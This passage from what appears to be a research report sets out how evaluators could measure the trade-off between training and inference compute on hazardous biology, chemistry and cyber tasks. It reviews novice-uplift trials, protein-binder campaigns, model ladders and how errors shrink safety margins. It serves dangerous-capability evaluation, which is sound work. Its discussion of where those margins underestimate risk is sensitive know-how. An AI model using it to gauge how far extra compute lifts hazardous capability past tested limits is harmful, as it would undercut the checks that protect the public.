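The choice of target mattered far more than the budget. On one target, 72 of 90 designs bound, while none of 90 bound to a bacterial protein called MBP, although other groups have reported designed binders for it. The software's scores gave almost no indication of which targets would be difficult. These scores came from programs that predict how a design and its target fit together and estimate the confidence of that prediction. The three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, and a target with a 60% hit rate had a median of 0.72.

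Within a target, the score was more useful. The designs that Claude ranked first bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all 30 designs in the same rankings. But the campaigns had already used some of the score's predictive value to select the designs. On an older collection of 3,532 designs, of which 11% were binders, the campaign's scoring method reached an average precision of 0.65, a measure of how consistently a ranking puts binders first. On Claude's designs, which had already passed through the same software, a similar score reached 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Seven predictors that had played no part in the ranking did slightly better, at 0.57. The two collections have different targets and designs, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are what one would expect if the search had selected candidates partly because of the software's errors.

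### When every cycle needs an experiment

Suppose a project runs in cycles. In each one, a model generates some candidates, software checks them, and the laboratory tests a single candidate that the software accepts. Use the same numbers as in the earlier example of a poor verifier: 5% of the candidates really work, and the software accepts 95% of those and 10% of the rest. One experiment then succeeds at most 33% of the time, as before. If the cycles are independent, more experiments raise the chance of at least one success:

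| Candidates per cycle | 1 experiment | 3 experiments | 10 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 70% | 98% |

If every candidate takes the same number of tokens, each row has ten times the token budget of the row above. The first tenfold increase is very valuable. With three experiments, the second increase adds 10 points and the third adds nothing. But going from three experiments to ten, with 10 candidates per cycle, adds 35 points.

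If a stronger model is used, for which 10% of candidates work, the tested candidate works up to 51% of the time, and at least one of three experiments succeeds up to 88% of the time. With three experiments, the weaker model cannot exceed 70% on any token budget, so there is no exchange rate above that level. Applying a margin from mathematics would mean attributing extra capability to a user with twenty times the tokens, even though that capability would never appear in laboratory results.

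The binder campaigns show how much the number of experiments matters in practice and where the example is too simple. Three campaigns produced 41 rankings of 30 designs each. Testing only the top design would have found a binder in 20 rankings, and testing the top five would have found one in 27. Testing all 30 found one in 36. The top five designs bound 44% of the time on average, so if their results had been independent, five tests would have succeeded in about 94% of the rankings instead of 66%. Failures cluster because a target that one design fails to bind tends to be difficult for the others too. This makes repeating the experiment or generating more candidates of the same kind less valuable than the table suggests.

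The example leaves out that a user can sometimes respond to a failed experiment by changing the approach. OpenAI tested this with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, by having GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory method for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, saw the results and proposed more. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient. Longer thinking between rounds may well have helped, since each result gave the model something new to reason about. But the experiment did not compare thinking budgets, and the number of rounds limited how much the model could learn.

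### Novices with and without a model

Trials with human participants test whether a model's answers help people who have to act on them. They compare people with and without access to a model, and none of the trials described here varied the model's inference compute. They can limit what is plausible, but they cannot provide either slope in an exchange rate.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied work that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, alternating between several leading models of 2025 and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked on longer tasks either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate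 as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline.

The models alone often did better still, even though they answered the written questions directly, without hours of discussion. Extra conversation with a novice evidently isn't equivalent to extra reasoning by the model. A person who cannot judge the answers may steer the model away from a right one or choose the wrong one of several. An evaluator who measures an inference slope on a model working alone should therefore expect a different, possibly much shallower, slope for a novice using it.

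One of the eight task sets was the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench), which tests agents on computer-based biology. Participants who could program attempted it by hand. SecureBio has also tested GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent on tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein design workflows. Performance on these tests should respond to inference compute much as it does on software tasks, because the agent can run its code and check the results. The scores cover only the work done before anything is made in a laboratory.

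*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had been short or had no more than ten participants. This one randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, which together model the laboratory skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

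Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the workflow, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and participants with models succeeded about six days sooner.

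The failures in the DNA task fit the argument about verifiers. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials earlier than those who didn't, but their requests were correct about as often. The models sped up the on-screen work, but the novices could not quickly tell when a suggestion was wrong.

The trial also contains the closest thing to an inference slope for laboratory work. Among participants with models, those who used more tokens per session had somewhat higher odds of success in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval is wide enough that there could be no relationship or quite a strong one. Participants were also not assigned to use more or fewer tokens. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit, and the most diligent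 ones may have asked more too, which would exaggerate it.

The pooled estimate sets a loose upper limit on the benefit of using ten times the tokens. Going from no model to an average of 23 prompts a day is a much bigger change than a tenfold increase in tokens, and it probably raised success by a factor of less than 2.6. Unless each further tenfold increase helps more than the last, ten times the tokens should have raised success by a smaller factor than that for the same people and models.

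The limit may not hold for other people or other models. METR (2026) published the reflections of one of the trial's senior authors, who points out that such a trial measures the model and its users together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs can help with troubleshooting. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so its results apply to the models of mid-2025 and provide little direct evidence about those of late 2026.

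### Automated laboratories and better simulators

The gap between laboratory work and checkable tasks may well shrink, as it already has in protein design. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, and recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. Better software has made most of those tests unnecessary. Biohub, a research organisation, expects its structure-prediction model ESMFold2 to move much of the initial search for antibody drugs into computation and to produce designs ready for testing within days.

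Better software would also make extra tokens more useful. If the software in the example accepted 1% of the candidates that don't work, instead of 10%, going from 10 to 100 candidates with one experiment would add 46 points instead of 7. A nearly flat inference slope measured today could therefore become steep once someone releases a better predictor, and a safety margin based on the old slope would then be too small.

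Automation addresses the other limit, the number of experiments. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply outside living cells. Over six rounds, the model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The Decoder reports that the cost fell by 40% compared with the previous best published method and the yield rose by 27%. Software checked every design before the robots ran it. This check catches experiments the equipment cannot perform, but not those that will give poor results.

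That project suited automation unusually well because the robots could run many small reactions at once and a machine could measure the outcome. Work that requires growing living cells for weeks, or whose results are hard to measure, would gain less. Where automation succeeds, it can allow a weaker model to match a stronger one by using more inference, even if it could not do so with fewer experiments. In the table, the weaker model with 100 candidates per cycle could not match the stronger one when both had three experiments. With ten experiments, the weaker model succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the stronger model with three. How much a user gains from extra tokens therefore depends on how many experiments that user can run, which an evaluator's token cap does not measure.

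## Measuring a rate in the hazardous domain

No published study seems to have measured a training slope and an inference slope on the same hazardous tasks. An evaluator could do this with existing kinds of tests, given suitable tasks, several models with known training compute, and enough tokens to run each model well past its usual budget. The main difficulty is keeping everything except compute constant.

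### Choosing tasks that models sometimes solve

If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the information each run gives about the slopes is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.048 when $p=0.05$, so the harder task needs about five times as many runs to give the same information. A task that no model ever solves gives no information about the slopes. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran coding agents 5,835 times with and without tight token caps. Their weaker model solved 11% of its tasks without a tight cap but failed in all 108 runs with one, so those runs can't show how its performance depends on the size of the cap.

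Tasks that models always solve also give no slope of performance against tokens, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite. When models never complete a task, credit for partial progress helps. No model AISI tested could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, but counting completed steps still gives a slope at smaller budgets.

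It is best to select the tasks using a pilot model that is excluded from the measurement. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the strongest model solved, some of those successes will be due to luck, and the training slope will look too steep. McFadyen and colleagues guard against a similar bias in parts of their analysis by excluding a model's own results when they estimate how hard each task is for it.

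When the hazardous tasks are too sensitive to run on many models, evaluators can use harmless proxy tasks that need the same skills. The proxies should also match the hazardous tasks in how a model can check its work, which tools it has and whether the developer removed relevant facts from the training data, since each of these can change the exchange rate.

### Building a model ladder

The models should differ in training compute and little else. Two are enough to calculate a slope, but a straight line fits any two points, so an evaluator who tests only a pair such as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b can't tell from the fit whether one of them is unusually good at the tasks. If models typically deviate from the trend by 0.2 in log-odds for reasons unrelated to compute, the training slope from two models 1 OOM apart has a standard error of at least 0.28, however many times the evaluator runs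 them. Five models spread evenly over 2 OOM would lower that minimum to 0.13.

Developers of fully open models publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can calculate each checkpoint's training compute from the model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, uses checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, to plot the trade-off between training and inference compute on grade-school mathematics. Its design is worth copying for biological, chemical and cyber tasks.

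Essential AI gave each checkpoint word problems with a worked solution that contained a deliberate mistake, followed by the word "Wait,". The model had to recover from the mistake to answer correctly. To measure the trade-off between training and inference compute, the researchers used two such prompts to keep the model reasoning, so that weaker checkpoints could match the scores of stronger ones. They then set target numbers of correct answers and, for each target, plotted an equal-performance curve of each checkpoint's training compute against the inference compute it needed, counting words instead of tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, the curves slope down as expected, so those with more training needed less inference compute.

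These checkpoints are all the same size, so the exchange rate is the same whether it is measured in FLOP or in words. But Essential AI doesn't give a numerical rate, and it left one checkpoint out of the plot as an outlier. An evaluator copying the design should count tokens, vary the budget at least tenfold, and report the rate with and without any outliers.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to be weaker than a finished model with the same training compute. If only the top model on the ladder is finished, the estimated training slope will be too steep.

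The same checkpoints could test whether a rate carries over between domains. Essential AI tested them on six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, and accuracy on all six rose with the logarithm of training compute, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.84 across 40 checkpoints. But it plotted the trade-off between training and inference compute for only one set of mathematics problems. Plotting it for all six would test the one-factor assumption directly and would probably take little extra work.

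Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied repeated attempts on a larger ladder of 106 checkpoints, at 12 levels of training compute spanning three orders of magnitude. None has more than 901 million parameters, so all would probably fail every serious cyber task. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more capable open family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and published checkpoints from every stage of development.

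Checkpoints from the first stage of training can't do much as agents, so the evaluator has to give every model on the ladder the same further training. Roberts and colleagues found that their conclusions about how to divide compute still held after fine-tuning, which is mildly reassuring. An evaluator can also measure the effect of the later stages separately. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the versions of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 that their developers released after each stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 built from one base model. These versions share most of their training compute, so differences between their inference slopes would come mainly from the later training.

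### Reading small budgets off long runs

Each model needs to run only at the largest budget. The evaluator can find the success rate at any smaller budget by counting successes that came after that budget was spent as failures, as AISI does for its time horizons. Separate runs at 2.5, 5, 10, 25 and 50 million tokens would take up to 1.85 times as many tokens as the 50-million-token runs alone. Using the same runs also removes much of the chance variation between budgets. But the points on the resulting curve are not independent, so the evaluator can't treat them as separate experiments when calculating uncertainty.

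This method doesn't work for a single written answer, because a model that stops partway through its reasoning hasn't answered yet. The evaluator has to run each reasoning setting separately instead.

The same long agent runs can also show what restarting would achieve. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short runs began to outperform one long run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. An attacker who can recognise success would choose whichever option works better at each budget, so the evaluator's curve should plot the better result.

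Cutting off long runs can mislead when a model adjusts its behaviour to a known budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of the questions correctly without being told the limit, and 12.8% when it saw a running count of its remaining calls. Without the count, its average number of searches barely rose, from 13.8 with a limit of 30 to 14.2 with a limit of 100.

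An agent told that it has 100 calls may use the first 10 to explore. Its score after those 10 calls would then be lower than if it had been told it had only 10. This would make the estimated inference slope too steep and $r$ too low.

Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit from knowing the budget. Agents that knew their token cap solved 57.9% of coding tasks, compared with 60.7% for agents that got an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The difference was −2.8 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +0.7. A running count of remaining tokens didn't help either. However, their main model was fairly small and the cap allowed it only about two attempts, so there was little to pace. The search experiment had no irrelevant text for comparison, so some of its gain may have come from the longer prompt.

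An evaluator also cannot assume that stronger models manage their budgets better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and how well it judged its remaining budget. It is safer to run each model on a sample of tasks with a small, enforced cap that the model is told about, and compare the results with the curve from the long runs.

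### Keeping the conditions the same

Small changes to the test can affect results as much as added compute does. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, adding the irrelevant sentence to the prompt raised success under the cap from 53.5% to 60.7%, or 0.29 in log-odds. If the inference slope is 1 log-odds unit per tenfold increase in tokens, doubling the tokens would have about the same effect. Every model on the ladder should therefore get exactly the same prompt.

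The same goes for tools, feedback and the rules for ending a run. A rule that stops runs in which the model repeats itself may stop weaker models more often and make their curves look flatter. Technical failures can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single call to the model hit a 90-minute timeout, instead of counting the run as a failure.

Published scores are a poor substitute for such a test. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 69% did not report a token limit and 93% did not report a limit on turns. An evaluator who measured a rate from those scores often wouldn't know how much inference compute each one reflects.

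### Fitting the two slopes

With the results in hand, the evaluator can fit both slopes at once:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}I$$

Here $b$ is the training slope and $c$ is the inference slope, both in log-odds per order of magnitude, so $r=b/c$ and $q=c/b$. The constant $a$ should differ between tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. The training term has the same form as in the scaling law of Truong and colleagues.

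The following success rates are invented:

| Training compute | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 18.2% | 35.4% |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 42.6% | 64.6% |

The stronger model gains 22.0 percentage points from extra tokens, and the weaker model gains 17.2. In log-odds, both gain 0.9, so the difference in points comes only from the shape of the S-curve. Training adds 1.2 log-odds at both budgets. With $b=1.2$ and $c=0.9$, $r$ is 1.33 and $q$ is 0.75.

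To match the stronger model's 42.6%, the weaker one would need $10^{1.33}$ million tokens, or about 22 million, which is more than the test allowed. A test can show two models performing equally well only if its range of token budgets, in orders of magnitude (OOM), is at least $r$ times the gap in their training compute. A range of 2.5 to 50 million tokens spans 1.3 OOM, so the largest $r$ it can measure for models one OOM apart is 1.3. Using models half an OOM apart doubles that limit to 2.6.

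The uncertainty of a ratio is harder to estimate than that of a single slope. Suppose $b$ and $c$ in the example have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.15. Fieller's method, a standard way to find an interval for a ratio, gives a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.12 for $q$ and 0.89 to 2.09 for $r$. For a user with twenty times the evaluator's tokens, the safety margin is about 9 times the training compute, with a range from 4 to 28.

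Now suppose that extra tokens hardly help and $c$ is 0.15 ± 0.15 (standard error), while $b$ is still 1.2 ± 0.15. The estimate of $r$ is 8, but the data are compatible with a $c$ of zero, which would make $r$ infinite. The 95% interval for $r$ therefore has no upper bound, and it includes some negative values because extra tokens might hurt performance. But $q$ is 0.125, with a usable interval of −0.12 to 0.39. Even at the top of that interval, using twenty times the tokens is equivalent to only about 3 times the training compute.

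So $q$ is the better ratio to report where inference helps little, but where training helps little, $b$ is close to zero and $q$ becomes the unstable ratio. Evaluators would do best to publish both slopes with their standard errors and any correlation between the errors, so that others can calculate either ratio.

In real data, the errors in the two slopes are rarely independent, because the same tasks contribute to both. A bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the tasks with replacement and fitting $c/b$ to each sample. Nabi and colleagues keep all the runs of a task together when they resample, while AISI resamples both tasks and runs. Neither procedure captures the error from individual models deviating from the trend, which only a longer ladder can reduce.

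### When training changes the inference slope

The formula assumes that an extra order of magnitude of tokens is worth the same to every model. To test this, the evaluator can add an interaction term, $u\,t\,i$, where $t$ and $i$ are the logarithms of training and inference compute, measured from the middle of the tested range. The exchange rate then depends on both:

$$r=\frac{b+u\,i}{c+u\,t}$$

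If $u=0.2$ in the invented example, a model with 1 OOM more training compute than the middle of the ladder has an inference slope of 1.1 instead of 0.9, and $q$ rises from 0.75 to 0.92. The margin for a twentyfold budget then rises from 9 times the training compute to almost 16 times.

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. In a simplified linear model with a perfect verifier, the share of tasks that remain unsolved after $k$ attempts is roughly $C\,k^{-v}$. More training lowers $C$ and raises $v$, so each additional attempt becomes more valuable. Eventually $v$ reaches a limit that depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Keeping the share of unsolved tasks constant gives

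$$r=\frac{1}{v}\left(-\frac{d\log_{10}C}{dt}+\frac{dv}{dt}\log_{10}k\right)$$

Before $v$ reaches its limit, $r$ varies with both training and the number of attempts. Afterwards the second term disappears, and $r$ is constant if $C$ falls as a power of training compute. Levi found this pattern in simulations and in two experiments, one on images that people label differently and one on mathematics. The theory covers repeated attempts, not longer reasoning, and measures training by the number of examples. The theory is a good reason to test for an interaction, but it doesn't provide a value for $u$.

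One of the formulas that Roberts and colleagues fitted has no such interaction. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, their loss (the average of $-\ln$ of the chance of success within $k$ attempts) is

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+\frac{G}{k^\gamma}$$

If all the extra training compute goes into data, setting $dL=0$ gives $r=\beta BD^{-\beta}/(\gamma Gk^{-\gamma})$. This rate falls as training grows and rises with the number of attempts, so an evaluator can't conclude that the exchange rate is constant just because training and attempts appear in separate terms of the formula.

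Results from frontier models suggest that the interaction depends on how a user allocates the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once the model had begun to solve tasks. Newer models had steeper curves on the cyber CTF tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between slope and release date. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. But splitting the same token budget into ten separate runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five non-cyber benchmarks. An evaluator could therefore find a positive interaction by measuring only long runs, or a negative one by measuring only repeated attempts.

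These slopes are in percentage points, so part of the trend may come from the S-curve, as in the invented example. Release date is also only a rough guide to training compute. Interactions are hard to detect even with a proper ladder. If the evaluator measures $c$ on two models 1 OOM apart, each with a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of $u$ is 0.28. A real interaction of 0.2 would usually go undetected, so it makes sense to report $q$ for the strongest model on the ladder as well as the average.

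### Which way errors push the rate

Most of the likely problems affect one slope more than the other. An error in $q$ shifts the margin in the same direction.

| Problem | Effect on the slopes | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| The real gap in training compute is larger than the estimate | $b$ too high | Too small |
| The models with more compute also have better data or later training | $b$ too high | Too small |
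| The smaller model learned from a larger model's answers | $b$ too low | Too large |
| The models with more compute refuse more often | $b$ too low, perhaps negative | Too large or meaningless |
| Longer reasoning leads to more refusals | $c$ too low | Too small |
| The grader accepts more wrong answers at larger budgets | $c$ too high | Too large |
| The evaluator cuts off runs in which the agent paced itself | $c$ too high | Too large |
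| Some models score near 0% or 100% | Both slopes hard to measure | Could be either |
| The ladder's models are weaker than those of concern | Unknown | Too small if training steepens the inference slope |

The first problem is common with closed models. If the evaluator assumes a gap of 1 OOM and the real one is 1.3, the fitted $b$ is 30% too high and a true $q$ of 0.75 comes out as 0.58. The same 0.3 OOM error matters less on a longer ladder, and over 2 OOM it would lower $q$ only to 0.65.

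Training on another model's answers is also common, even among open models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million examples from two other models. Olmo's own compute total doesn't include the compute used to train those two models. If smaller models on a ladder gain more from such examples than larger ones do, training compute will seem to matter less than it does.

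The weakness of open models is harder to correct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Fully open ladders lag further, since *Olmo 3* claims only to have narrowed the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size. If newer models make better use of extra tokens on cyber tasks, a $q$ measured on an open ladder will be too low for the models that most worry evaluators.

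### Runs and costs

For cyber tasks, the cost is moderate. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, as in McFadyen and colleagues' CTF data, a ladder of four models needs 1,420 runs. These would cost about $14,000 at AISI's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, or $85,000 at AISI's upper limit of $60 per run. Some software tasks need far more tokens, and AISI mentions one on which a model used up to a billion. If cost rose in proportion to tokens, each such run would cost about $200, and 1,420 of them would cost $284,000.

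Those 1,420 runs would still leave a fair amount of uncertainty. Nabi and colleagues could measure a difference in success rates to within about 3.5 percentage points with 544 runs in each condition. The same calculation for 71 tasks and 355 runs per model gives about 5 points, or 0.2 in log-odds near the middle of the scale. The real uncertainty would probably be larger, because the difference between two models varies more from task to task than the difference between two prompts given to one model.

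Written questions need far fewer tokens than cyber tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, so four models making five attempts each at a set that size would produce 6,440 answers at each reasoning setting. If the answers were as long as o3-mini's on ChemIQ at its three settings, the total would be about 180 million tokens, less than four cyber runs at the 50-million limit. Truong and colleagues could estimate scaling from only 50 questions per benchmark, but they first used existing responses to determine how hard each question was. For a hazardous question set, someone would have to collect those responses first.

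Laboratory work is at the opposite extreme. The trial of novices described earlier compared two groups and cost $1.9 million. Testing four models at two token budgets would take eight groups and cost about $7.6 million if the cost rose in proportion. With success rates of around 5% on the core tasks, even a trial of that size would probably be too small to measure either slope.

Training the ladder can take more compute than testing it. Extra models with a tenth and a hundredth of the main model's compute would add 11% to the total training compute, and spacing the models half an order of magnitude apart over the same range would add about 46%. Developers may already have suitable models, because they train small ones to predict the performance of large ones, as in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Using checkpoints saved during the main run would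 take almost no extra compute beyond the later training each would need.

### What outsiders can and can't measure

An outside evaluator with ordinary access can measure the inference slope of any model whose token budget or reasoning setting it can control. By testing models from several generations, it can also convert tokens into months of progress, as in the cyber comparison, though not into training compute. It does this by replacing $\log_{10}T$ in the regression with the release date in months, so that $c/b$ is the number of months equivalent to a tenfold increase in tokens.

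Outsiders can measure a true exchange rate on open ladders, but only for fairly weak models and for tasks that those models sometimes solve. For closed frontier models, they need the developer's help. The fit depends only on differences in $\log_{10}T$, so the developer could disclose the ratio of two models' training compute, say 3.2, without disclosing either total. Outsiders could then calculate $b$ for the pair, though with all the uncertainty of a two-model ladder.

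Only a developer can set up the cleaner version of the experiment with models near the frontier. It has the intermediate checkpoints and exact training records, and it can give every model the same later training. It can also switch off refusals and compare versions trained with and without the hazardous data. An outside evaluator could still choose the tasks, keep them private and run the tests on models the developer supplies.

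## Deciding whether to borrow a rate when none can be measured

An evaluator who can't measure an exchange rate in a hazardous domain could borrow one from another domain, as researchers who study the economics and regulation of AI already do. Whether this is wise depends on the purpose, because an error that hardly matters in an economic forecast can make a safety margin far too small.

### Who already uses a general rate

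The 0.7 rule of thumb comes from a formula in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the earlier version of Ord's report. The formula adds a model's orders of magnitude of pretraining compute to 0.7 times its orders of magnitude of inference compute. Ord warns there that relying too much on such formulas could hide how much the benefit depends on the task. In the later report, Ord estimates that using ten times the inference compute can help as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. He also suggests that regulators might rely more on tests of what models can do with large inference budgets, which would not require an exchange rate.

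The economic model *GATE* has a rate built in. If $C_T$ is the training compute of the largest model and $\iota$ is the factor by which users can multiply its inference compute, the model's effective compute is

$$C_T\times\iota^{1/m}$$

Here $m$ is the exchange rate $r$. It defaults to 2, which makes $q$ 0.5, and users of the model can set it from 1 to 4. The default limit on $\iota$ is 100,000, so $\iota$ can add at most 2.5 OOM of effective training compute. With the most extreme settings available, this maximum ranges from 0.75 to 7 OOM.

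*GATE* applies one value of $m$ to every task in the economy. Errors on individual tasks may partly cancel in an economy-wide total, but an evaluator worried about one kind of attack has no such protection. A low $q$ is also cautious for forecasting automation but not for evaluating risk, where it gives a small safety margin.

Anyone arguing about training-compute thresholds needs a general rate, because a threshold applies to a model whatever people use it for. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and California's AI safety law sets one at $10^{26}$. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require oversight above $10^{22}$. Ruiloba Portilla examined whether inference could undermine such limits, as in Ord's example of a $10^{24}$ FLOP model that, given 10,000 times the inference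 compute, performs like a $10^{27}$ FLOP model. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that a rate of 1.4, together with diminishing returns, makes this slightly less worrying.

The rate doesn't weaken the argument, because an $r$ of 1.4 is a $q$ of 0.71, almost exactly Ord's value. Replacing 3 OOM of training compute would take 4.2 OOM of inference compute instead of 4, or only 3.5 at the rate of 1.16 calculated from the post's token counts. The disagreement is about how far inference can replace training before extra tokens stop helping, so defenders of a threshold need evidence about that limit more than about the rate.

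These uses also provide little independent support for one another, because all three draw on Villalobos and Atkinson's survey. Ord's essay relies on it and on Jones, *GATE* takes its default from it, and Ruiloba Portilla cites it as confirmation.

### Inference budgets in safety frameworks

Safety frameworks and official codes call for developers to test models with realistic inference budgets, and none appears to rely on an exchange rate. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) accept that risk assessments should include the inference compute they can reasonably foresee being available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the code more specifically requires developers to get as much out of a model as potential misusers could, for example by adapting the inference compute.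 The institute's comparison of developers includes flexible token limits in cyber tests, and success within five attempts in some tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce for these models from August 2026. METR (2025) used the code and California's law to draft an example of a developer's safety framework. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" in evaluations, but the phrase doesn't specify their size. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the margin a developer has chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the basic inputs to risk management were underdeveloped across the industry, and that outsiders had little basis for judging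 whether current practices were adequate.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an idea of the budgets developers use. Meta allowed Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, 65,536 output tokens, the highest setting used by any of the tested models' developers. In the cyber tests, the model had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Meta chose 15 minutes because it had seen almost no additional successes after that. For biology and chemistry, Meta reported average scores instead of the best of several attempts. This makes sense because an attacker can tell when a break-in has worked but may not recognise the one right answer among ten about a laboratory method.

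Meta compared Code World Model with three open models that anyone could already download, instead of adding a margin. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 Cybench challenges, the others solved between 7 and 11, and Meta concluded that releasing it would add little risk. This comparison needs no exchange rate if all the models gain equally from extra inference compute, but the two gpt-oss models gained very unequally on some of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks. Repeating Meta's comparison at a second, larger inference budget would show whether the ranking holds.

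### The case for and against borrowing

Borrowing a rate takes little work and is better than the usual alternative, which is to report a score under a token cap without commenting on larger budgets. Doing that in effect assumes a $q$ of zero, which is plainly wrong for cyber tasks. The published rates also agree to some extent, with an $r$ of 1.18 in Hex and 1.16 on GPQA. Because a board game and a set of science questions have so little in common, a shared value would be some evidence for a general one.

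However, the Hex rate is in FLOP and the GPQA rate is in tokens, so the agreement may be an accident. The published rates are also a biased sample. Researchers can calculate a rate only where a weaker model catches up with a stronger one. Tasks on which it never does, perhaps including the hardest MATH problems, have a $q$ near zero and are left out. Tasks on which more training hardly helps can have a very high $q$, but they are missing too, because nobody chooses them to study scaling. So $q$ probably varies more across all tasks than the published rates suggest.

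Rates measured under favourable conditions may not hold in other settings. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models as general-purpose agents instead of giving each domain its own set-up, and performance fell substantially. Gains from longer runs levelled off, and additional attempts helped less than they could have because the models often failed to choose the correct one.

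McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a task's subject may matter less than whether the model can use extra compute productively, by searching, revising, using tools or checking its own work. If so, subject is the wrong basis for choosing which rate to borrow. For example, a rate measured on software repair might suit an agent that runs biological software better than a rate measured on a biology exam would.

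### Which way the error runs

Suppose a user's budget is $g$ orders of magnitude larger than the evaluator's. The evaluator treats the tested model as if it had $10^{qg}$ times its actual training compute. If the borrowed value is wrong, the right margin differs from the stated one by a factor of

$$10^{(q_{\text{true}}-q_{\text{borrowed}})\,g}$$

A borrowed $q$ makes the margin too small if the domain's true $q$ is higher, and larger than necessary if it is lower. For a user with twenty times the tokens, a borrowed $q$ of 0.7 gives a margin of 8. If the true value is 1.2, the margin should have been 36. If it is 0.2, a margin of 1.8 would have been enough. The margin is wrong by a factor of 4.5 in both cases, and the error grows with the number of tokens the user has. With 1,000 times the tokens, the same error in $q$ makes the margin wrong by a factor of 32.

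The safe direction reverses if an evaluator tests at a large budget and then argues that ordinary users, with smaller budgets, would get a weaker model. A borrowed $q$ that is too high then makes the model look safer than it is. An evaluator testing an agent can avoid this risk by using the same runs to count the tasks it had solved at the smaller budget.

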